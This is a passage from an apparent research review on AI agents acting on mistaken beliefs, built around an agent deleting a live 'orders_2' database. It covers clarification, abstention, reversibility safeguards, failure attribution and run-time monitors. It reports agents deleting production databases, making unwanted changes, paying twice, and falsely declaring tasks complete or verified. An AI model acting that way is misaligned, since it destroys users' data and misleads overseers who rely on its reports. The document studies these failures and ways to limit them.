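An agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it resolves four of five gaps by asking fifty questions, it has $R = 0.8$ but $P = 0.08$, for a score of 0.145.

The four models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given complete instructions, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and acted on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. The orders_2 agent resembles the GPT models because it thinks it knows which database is the test copy, so it has no reason to ask.

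When an agent should ask for clarification depends on what information is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information to agents at fixed points in their runs. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the true goal a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, close to the 80% with full instructions. Success fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and by 70% the clarification no longer helped. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat until about halfway. The groups of tasks were small, and a task counted as a success if any of three attempts worked.

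On their own, the models in that study asked too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A question can come later if the aim is to prevent a deletion rather than to finish the task well, and one at step 40 would still have saved orders_2.

Telling an agent to ask more questions is a poor remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that unnecessary questions take effort from the user without improving the result, and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers.

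Training looks more promising. Li and colleagues propose rewarding a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, with a separate reward for asking when the request is ambiguous. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned something general about recognizing what it didn't know.

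### Knowing when not to act

An agent can also stop and decline. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but refuse or ask in the other because of a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

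The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. They did worst when two sources conflicted, for example when a file's metadata gave the year of the approved version as 2024 and the official register gave 2025. They got 28% of those pairs right, compared with 67% when a tool was missing.

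Seven models noticed a problem too late, cancelling a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The models were about equally cautious whatever the stakes, declining 63% of the tasks that would change something and 62% of those that only asked for information. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already revealed it.

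Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested a false premise that comes from the request itself. They gave coding agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers call this an action bias, and it eased only when the instructions explicitly presented doing nothing as a way to succeed. An operator can easily add such an instruction. For example, the engineer could have told the agent that finding no test data to delete would be a good result.

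### Whether better models will solve the problem

It seems that a more capable model would avoid most of these failures, and newer models do avoid many of them. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 79.7% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3%, compared with 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The leading models now do about as well when they have to ask for information as the April models did when they were given all of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

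SAFEACTBENCH tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and most of the other studies used even older models. The best models available now therefore probably fail less often than these studies found.

Newer models don't always improve, though. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3% on HiL-Bench, below the earlier GPT-5.5's 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back from one generation to the next, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Within a single model, success on a task that called for action barely predicted success on the paired task that called for holding back. Restraint seems to be a separate skill that developers have to train and measure, and a developer who tracks only completed tasks could fail to notice it getting worse.

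The HiL-Bench scores also overstate how well an agent would do on live data. They count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, but an agent with permission to delete a database has only one attempt. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

The developers themselves are cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic acknowledges in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

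Even if a better model makes far fewer errors, the number that remain depends on how much work agents do. Suppose a company's agents delete 1,000 databases and folders a week, and a better model cuts wrong deletions from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand. The company would go from ten wrong deletions a week to one every ten weeks. That would strongly justify switching models, but the company would still have good reason to check deletions, since nobody knows in advance which one will be wrong.

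Better reasoning is also limited by the evidence an agent can get. The orders_2 agent misread an accurate file, and a more careful model would probably have read it correctly. But if the file had been out of date and listed orders_2 as a test copy, a careful reading would have led to the same deletion. To avoid it, the agent would have had to doubt a genuine company record and check for recent orders. An agent that doubted every record that much would spend much of its time confirming things that were true.

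## The view that some errors will pass and their damage must be limited

Some false premises will still get through even if engineers test more facts, record more history and train better models. A company can prepare for them by limiting how much an agent's actions can change, slowing those actions down or making them reversible.

The main advantage of limiting damage is that it works even when nobody knows which premise is false. A good backup restores orders_2 whether the agent misread the configuration file, the file was out of date or the engineer asked for the wrong thing. *Parallax* (2026), a security design for agents, saves a copy of whatever a destructive action is about to change, in case every earlier defence fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that how hard it is to undo a completed action depends on the tools, so a better model or prompt can't make it easier.

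Many of the tools that agents use have irreversible effects. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 irreversible. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, agreeing with the draft on 75 and putting 67 in a more serious class.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup of orders_2 would meet the first condition. The second fails if only an administrator can restore the backup, and the third fails once a customer notices that an order is missing.

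### Narrow credentials and separate environments

Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, offers access tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project. Abdelwahab adds that a project token can cover just one environment, such as staging. A token for the test environment would have stopped the deletion of orders_2, provided someone had assigned each database to the correct environment.

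A credential can also limit the operation instead of the target, so nobody has to know which database is live. The agent's role could let it disconnect a database and mark it for deletion, but not erase it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* recommend separate credentials for different levels of risk. Under their scheme, agents may read files and make local edits freely, an email needs a person's approval of that exact email, and deleting data needs two people. In the orders_2 case, the second person might remember that the database is live.

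On Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, every app now has a development database and a production database. According to Replit, its agent can change only the development database. It reads production data through a read-only copy, and changes to the production database's structure wait until the user publishes the app and approves them. With this setup, an agent that mistook orders_2 for a test copy could not have deleted it. Someone still has to assign each database to the right environment, but only once, so agents don't have to work it out during each run.

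Barring an agent from live data also stops it from doing legitimate work there. A Replit user who wants to correct a customer's record in the production database has to edit it by hand.

### Delayed deletion and backups

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab explains that the software marks the volume and schedules its deletion for later. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake before it ends. Replit disables access to a removed database immediately but keeps the data for seven days. If orders_2 worked that way, the shop would stop taking orders at once, which would alert the engineer with a week left to restore the database. The engineer would not get this warning if the database kept running until the final hour of the delay.

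The delay also has to cover every way of deleting the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command run inside a live database destroyed its tables. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a volume, but this volume was intact and the command was valid. Railway couldn't reverse the command without a backup. An agent with permission to run such commands could empty orders_2 without triggering the delay.

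A backup is safest where the agent's credential can't reach it. The orders_2 agent is allowed to delete any database whose name begins with "orders", so it could also delete a copy called orders_2_backup on the same server. PocketOS recovered fully because Railway kept other copies elsewhere.

Last night's backup would lack today's orders, so Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which saves a log of every change in separate storage and can rebuild the database as it was at any moment in the log. This works well if people notice the loss quickly, but it also erases any work they have done since the moment they restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with text files that a second person had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's,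 and left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line.

An error can also go unnoticed for longer than backups are kept. Railway's *Backups* gives retention periods of 6 days for daily copies, 27 for weekly and 89 for monthly. In Hunt's example, nobody noticed the wrong update for six weeks, so only a monthly copy would still have the old values. That copy would lack all the later changes, so someone would have to find the damaged rows and repair them individually. Longer retention gives people more time to notice an error, but it doesn't make this repair easier.

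### Staged commits and compensation

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds back an agent's changes until it has examined them together. The agent writes and deletes files in a shadow copy that only it can see, and its messages and network requests wait in an outbox. The software then either applies the changes and releases the messages, or discards everything. In a test of 45 workflows that broke a rule, it stopped all of them, while defences adapted from existing products stopped 14. In one of these workflows, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed.

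The workflows involved leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions, which Cordon's rules were written to catch. Deleting orders_2 is one permitted operation on one permitted target, so similar rules would probably let it through. Staging would help more if the engineer used it to rehearse the deletion on a copy of the system, where the shop's tests would fail before any customer was affected.

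Staging seems to make agents only slightly less useful. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a person approved every request, the average time for the 45 risky workflows rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval.

A later action can sometimes offset a change that has already taken effect. Database researchers call a series of steps with such compensating actions a saga, and *SagaLLM* (2025) applied the idea to language-model agents. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe software that logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If a later step fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, the software runs the reversing tools, starting with the one for the most recent call.

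This wouldn't have saved orders_2, because the deletion would have reported success and nothing would have started the recovery. Perera and colleagues also assume that a tool without a known reversal has no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification and which is wrong for a deletion. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the action and shows them to the person who approves it. Seeing that orders_2 could not be recovered might have prompted the engineer to look more closely.

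### Why agents are harder to roll back than databases

A database can abandon an unfinished transaction cleanly because all the changes are in its own records and aren't yet permanent. An agent makes changes in several places, including its context, its files and the services it calls. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (*AgentRewind*, 2026) measured what happens when software restores only some of these places. They had GPT-5.4 attempt 82 long engineering tasks and let it return to an earlier point when it got stuck.

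| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Earlier context and files, plus a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and the note, but not the earlier context | 65.9% |
| Earlier context and files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier context and the note, but not the earlier files | 43.9% |

Restoring the context without the files did worse than restoring nothing, probably because the agent then read a history that no longer matched its files. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a safety reviewer that could reject actions before they ran, and GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with it than with no intervention. This supports recovering from errors over rejecting actions in advance, at least for work confined to files. But these agents learned from an automatic grader which requirement they had failed, whereas the orders_2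 agent had no grader to detect its error.

An abandoned attempt can also leave traces that are harder to see. The server that runs a model stores intermediate calculations in a cache to avoid repeating them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed 25 of 63 decisions, even though the attempt's text was gone. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

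Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its actions in outside services. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. If the software acts first, the interruption leaves a payment with no record, and the restored agent pays again. If it records first, the agent finds a record of a payment that never happened and skips it. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows when the software acted first and in 93 when it recorded first. Because the researchers chose the worst moment for the interruption, these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs, but they do show that neither order solves it.

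Ordinary programs have this difficulty too. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that the correctness proof for Durable Functions, a system that resumes interrupted programs, excludes external calls because retrying them can produce visible duplicates. Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

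### Payments that go through twice

The standard defence against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique code that the program attaches to each payment. The payment service carries out only one payment per code. This works if a retry carries the same code, but a restored agent may write a new one.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that generates a reference number and sends Bob $500 with it. The agent crashes, and the software restores it to a point before the transfer. It then generates a different number, so the bank treats the repeated transfer as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In the paper's tests, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The paper describes a payee who causes the crash deliberately, but an accidental crash at the same moment would have the same effect. None of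 the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in the paper guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

In an unbroken run, agents use the key well because it is still in their context. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated services that sometimes failed to confirm an action. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Checking before a retry is less reliable, because the first request may still be on its way. The agent finds no payment and sends another, and then both arrive. The stronger models created duplicates in 56% of such cases. When they had to wait up to an hour before checking, they got the right result 84% of the time, compared with 92% in under a minute when keys were available. People can't rely on the agent to report the problem either, since agents declared the task complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

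One remedy for restored agents is to have ordinary software create the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the action itself:

$$
k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{contents},\ \text{time window})
$$

If the contents include a reference number that the agent makes up each time, the key still changes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by deriving the key from selected fields only, which for a payment might be the recipient, the amount and the invoice number. Without the invoice number, the service would treat two genuine $500 payments to Bob on the same day as duplicates and block the second.

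### Actions that nobody can take back

An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but not a first payment to the wrong person. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged. Deleting a message or restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure of information that people have already read.

For such actions, *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* recommends committing in small steps. In its example, an agent sends a cryptocurrency payment to the right address on the wrong blockchain. The amount is normal, the address is on the approved list and a simulated transfer succeeds, but the recipient can't access the money. Sending a tiny test payment first and asking the recipient to confirm it through another channel would reveal the mistake with little money at risk. The equivalent for orders_2 is to block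 access to the database for a day before deleting it. The essay notes that a test can give false confidence. If the company used the database only for its monthly accounts, a day without access wouldn't reveal that it was still needed.

A finance department might prefer to accept some losses, as it does with fraud. But according to the essay, fraud losses are predictable because they come from many independent events, whereas an agent with one wrong address can use it for every later payment. A cap on total spending, with a pause to confirm that earlier payments reached the right people, would limit that kind of loss.

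Asking a person before every action that is hard to reverse would produce many requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to the records of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without one. People would probably approve most of these requests without much thought, as the users in Anthropic's data did. Defenders of this view would answer that requests become unnecessary as more actions become reversible. But in these records, saving a copy first removed just one request, because the researchers allowed it only for additions to private files. Railway's delayed deletion goes further because it makes a whole class of dangerous actions reversible for every customer.

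*Parallax* concedes that its saved copies can't reverse effects outside the system, and it recommends a person's approval for irreversible external actions.

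## Where errors enter a run and whether the evidence to catch them was there

The four views suit different kinds of failure. If agents usually go wrong early and later turn up evidence of the mistake, a check that reads the run can find that evidence. If the run holds no such evidence, the check has to query the outside systems itself. Where no query can settle the question, people have to rely on backups and delays. Researchers have read enough failed runs to give a rough idea of which situation is common.

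### When the mistakes began

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failures on research questions, and seven came from a second collection.

A run from a simulated software company illustrates the problem. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, which would have been sensible if the real Alex had received the question.

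For each failed run, the researchers recorded an origin and a symptom. The origin is the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the final failure. The symptom is the step where the system gave its wrong final answer, or where the run ended without an answer. In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through, and the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length.

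The distance is less informative than it looks because the symptom comes at or near the end by definition, so the distance mostly measures how much of the run was left when the agent went wrong. Two thirds of the Who&When sample were also short runs, with a median length of nine steps, so an origin at 18% would be about the second step. In the longer runs, the median distance was 18 steps, which is closer to the orders_2 story.

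In 71 of the 95 runs, the mistake first affected the agents' plans and beliefs. Most commonly, at 42%, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact or a result, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had observed. The orders_2 mistake is a misreading. The symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps after a misreading, compared with five after an invention. This may mean that misreadings are harder to notice, but there were only ten of them.

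### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistake before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, that evidence was already available when the agent made the mistake. The orders_2 run would belong with those 32, because the configuration file shows that orders_2 is the source of the nightly copy.

Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. These last two groups make up 88% of the runs that had evidence. In one of these runs, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

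An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the mistaken belief or other faulty state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop.

These results make agents look more careless than they are, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the mistake that caused each failure. If an agent had noticed the evidence and fully repaired its mistake, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The sample was therefore almost certain to contain no successful repairs, and the 88% isn't the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general. The 72% is more useful for judging checks, but it could be too low because the sample excludes runs in which the evidence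 led to a repair. It could also be too high, because the annotator knew that each run had failed and was looking for contradictions.

Claude annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one, and no person has checked a sample of its records. The researchers did compare the steps Claude marked as the origins of errors with the steps that human labellers of Who&When had marked as decisive. The two matched exactly in 45% of the 88 runs and within one step in 59%. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Earlier choices are expected because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run, and the wrong belief may have entered a plan before that step.

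The runs also come from systems that are at least a year and a half old, and newer models may make better use of the evidence. Most of the tasks were question answering, with some programming. All of them ran in sandboxes and none changed a shared or outside system, so the sample has no equivalent of deleting orders_2. The models tested in *AgentAbstain* were about equally cautious whatever the stakes, so agents may not read more carefully before a dangerous action.

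### Which controls would have reached the mistakes

The annotator also judged which controls could have seen each mistake and acted on it. Several controls could count for the same run, and the annotator marked one as the most direct. These are the main ones:

| Control | Share of runs it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent didn't use | 74% | 11 |
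| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| A policy on actions while the agent runs | 32% | 3 |

Of these remedies, a policy on actions is the closest to an ordinary permission check, and it was seldom the most direct. Provenance was the most direct remedy more often than any other, mainly because a system that refuses to store facts without a source would reject invented ones. It would help less with orders_2, where the belief had a genuine source.

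Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have restarted with the same fault. This limits what the rollback methods described earlier can fix, at least when they restore the agent without telling it what went wrong.

These are all opinions about what might have helped, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The 74% for an independent judge is especially uncertain. A judge could read the evidence, but so could the agents, and the judge would still have to recognise what the evidence meant.

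The judge would also have to check the right thing. In 44 runs, an agent or tool checked the work and wrongly approved it. The original mistake was a wrong decision in 16 of these, made-up information in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misreading in four and a faulty task description in two. Depending on the case, the verifier should have looked for the source of a claim, examined the environment, or gone back to the user's request, and a general instruction to "verify the result" doesn't specify which of these to do.

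### Early errors and late signs in coding agents

The Villanova paper cites a much larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,794 runs by seven models working at a command line. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and settled the labels. They marked the decisive error, which determined the failure; "lock-in", the point after which the agent never recovered; and the first visible sign of trouble.

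| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median gap between error and lock-in within a run, when the agent could still recover, was one step. Subtracting the medians in the table gives about five steps, but the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median gap. In 39% of the runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. "Recoverable" is a judgement made in hindsight, since nobody knows what a later correction would have achieved.

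In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version control program reported that the folder wasn't a repository. The agent was allowed to write all the files it created, so a permission check would not have blocked them. Gemini CLI lost Gupta's files after a similar mistake about a folder.

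Zhao and colleagues define false premises as unverified assumptions about the task or the environment. These were the largest single cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%. Misreading output accounted for another 4.4%, and ignoring evidence the agent had seen accounted for 4.1%. The orders_2 mistake, misreading an accurate source, is therefore fairly rare in this data.

In the coding study, 57.9% of decisive errors occurred although the information needed to avoid them was already available. In the Villanova sample, contrary evidence was present when the mistake occurred in only 32 of 95 runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the coding study counts information the agent could have looked up, whereas the Villanova study counts only what had already appeared in the run. A check limited to the contents of the run can't use information the agent hasn't looked up.

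Unlike the Villanova sample, the coding study also includes successful runs, 610 in total. In 71% of them, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones before lock-in. Some of this difference may come from easier tasks or clearer error messages.

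These models date from 2025 and include Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Current models complete more of these tasks, and the study can't show whether their remaining errors also come early.

### Acting before the evidence is in

An agent can also do harm before it has gathered any evidence. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with pairs of office tasks. In nearly every pair the request is identical, but a company record makes it authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice to a new recipient should confirm that the company has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank details. If the agent opens the policy and the bank details at the same time, and the verification turns out to have failed, it has broken the rule even if it then refuses to pay.

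Across 100 pairs and 11 model configurations, agents committed 1,115 violations in the unauthorized versions:

| Type of violation | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading a protected source before checking the condition for access | 78.3% |
| Changing or disclosing something before gathering enough evidence | 12.4% |
| Making a wrong decision after gathering enough evidence | 9.3% |

These shares depend heavily on the choice of tasks, because 42 of the 100 restrict what the agent may read. On the oldest tasks, which have no such restrictions, none of the violations were premature reads. Excluding premature reads leaves about 240 violations, of which 57% came before the agent had enough evidence and 43% after. Wrong decisions on sufficient evidence are therefore a large share of the harmful actions, though a small share of all violations. Two models from one family, Doubao-Seed, committed 86% of the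 unverified changes and disclosures, so the average describes the other nine models poorly.

Premature reads are hard to catch with a check that relies on the run's history, because four in five happened at the agent's first step, when there was no history. The check would need to be given the access rule in advance and apply it to the read itself. Claude Code, by contrast, lets the agent read project files freely.

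As a remedy, Zhao and Lin gave agents a short checklist in a separate set of tasks. It named the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether the conditions held. On the 12 tasks with restricted reads, four models had success rates between 30.6% and 86.1% without the checklist and between 97.2% and 100% with it. The agents could apply the rule once they knew which facts to look for. This fits the SAFEACTBENCH finding that agents mostly fail by acting too early. But as with preconditions, someone has to identify the right facts before the agent starts work.

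### Locating the decisive step after a failure

Finding the mistake should be easier once a run is over and known to have failed. Researchers call this failure attribution, and most of them test it on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Teams of agents assembled by an algorithm produced 126 of the runs, each with at most ten steps. A hand-crafted system produced the other 58, which are longer and harder. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

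The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. For a failed run with a single decisive step, this can be written as

$$
t^* = \min\{\, t : f(\tau'_t) = o^* \text{ for some correction of step } t \,\}
$$

Here $\tau'_t$ is the run with step $t$ corrected and the later steps adapted to match, $f$ gives a run's final answer, and $o^*$ is the correct answer. In 2025, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

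Later steps often look worse than the one that caused them. A plausible but wrong argument in a tool call can lead to a string of error messages and failed retries, and a method that scores each step separately will tend to blame the last retry. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, try to avoid this by working through the run in stages:

1. A language model describes how the task should have gone. It sees the task, the available agents and tools, and the wrong answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' reasoning can't mislead it.
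2. The model summarises the run at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps.
3. It labels the links between those steps. A later step may introduce a new error, build on an old one, or correct it.
4. It takes up to three leading candidates and judges whether correcting each would have produced the right answer. It then compares its choice with the neighbouring steps.

FALAT found the exact step in up to 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. It came within five steps of the right one in up to 53.4% of the hand-crafted runs.

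Several newer methods score a little higher. The method in *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint or a description of the failure, traces backwards from it, and evaluates hypothetical repairs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, which selects the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them, along with the surrounding steps, to another method. The paper also reports results for FAMAS, which runs the task repeatedly and compares the runs.

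Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use a model's internal calculations. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step $i$ an error score $E_i$ that reflects how far it departs from the usual pattern of steps. It then raises the score of a step if suspicious later steps depend on it:

$$
\text{new score of step } i = E_i + \gamma A_i
$$

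Here $A_i$ is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model pays to step $i$ when it processes each of them. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the adjustment. If an early step scores 2, the later steps that draw on it have a weighted average of 6, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the early step's score becomes $2 + 0.5 \times 6 = 5$. This moves blame from the failed retries back to the call that caused them.

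The table gives each method's best score for naming the exact step:

| Method | Hand-crafted runs | Short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FALAT | 29.1% | 46.0% |
| SIRCA | 31.0% | 51.6% |
| DuoTrace with another method | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| SOAP | 34.5% | 47.6% |
| FAMAS | 41.4% | 23.8% |

The scores on the hand-crafted runs are too close to rank most of these methods, because there are only 58 runs and each one changes a score by 1.7 percentage points. FALAT and SIRCA differ by about one run. SOAP's 34.5% comes from only half of the runs, and is an average of ten correct out of 29. FAMAS has the best score on the hard runs and the worst on the easy ones. It also needs to repeat the task, which is unsafe if the task involves destructive actions such as deleting databases.

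*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 52.7% across all 184 runs, but only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. The same method scores 80.3% on text runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro, in which researchers inserted the errors. Asking a model to read the whole run and name the step with the error already scores about 70% there, so the newer collection is probably just easier.

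Jiang and colleagues ran SIRCA with five recent models and found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its score. On the hand-crafted runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.6% and Kimi-K3 scored 31.0%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that larger models weren't consistently better when they simply read the run and answered.

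The labels may account for some of the difficulty. The Villanova group searched the text of the 58 hand-crafted runs and found that 26 had crashed after a content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of the 25, the agent labelled as responsible is not the orchestrator, even though the filter had rejected the orchestrator's request. Correcting the labelled step probably would not always have saved these runs, so a low score on them may not be due entirely to the method.

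Many failures also have no decisive step in the strict sense. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer service runs, looking for a database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task, and the label marks where it stopped. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, but it did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step. Those failures matter most for permission checks because an action caused the damage.

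### What a check can see while the agent is still working

A check during the run has less to go on than these methods, because the outcome and the later steps aren't available yet. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a coding run and asked whether the agent had already passed the point of lock-in. Given only the name of the task, the model caught 18.2% of the runs that had. Given the task's main requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. For failures caused by false premises, adding the requirements raised the figure from 15% to 32%. A check should therefore include the user's full request in its input, which is easy to arrange.

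The warnings usually came too late to help. At most 8.7% of failures triggered one before lock-in. The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but half of the test runs had failed. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 runs are failing, and the monitor catches 28.8% of those and wrongly flags 2.5% of the sound ones, which is about its false alarm rate early in successful runs. It would raise 29 correct alarms and 248 false ones, so about one alarm in ten would be right.

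Two other experiments measured how well a monitor can rank unfinished runs by risk. Both used AUROC, the chance that the monitor rates a failing run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a second model reading the first half of a web research run scored 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence. By the end of the run, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.933 compared with 0.806. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 0.742 from the first quarter of coding runs, compared with 0.629 for a simpler method, although it is unclear from the data whether the improvement was real. These signals could help people decide which runs to look at, but they are too weak to justify blocking an action.

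A permission check, however, has a narrower task than any of these monitors. It only has to determine whether one proposed action rests on a true premise, not predict how the run will end or name the step where the agent went wrong. The action also indicates what to look for, so a reviewer considering the deletion of orders_2 can search the run for everything the agent has read about orders_2. None of the monitoring experiments tested a question that specific, so their low scores don't rule out a useful check.

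Whether a check can catch the error also depends on when the action happens. In the coding runs, the first visible sign came at about step 16, which would often be before a deletion at step 41 but after one at step 10. The Villanova figure of 72% counts all the evidence that appeared before the final answer, so a check on an earlier action would find less.

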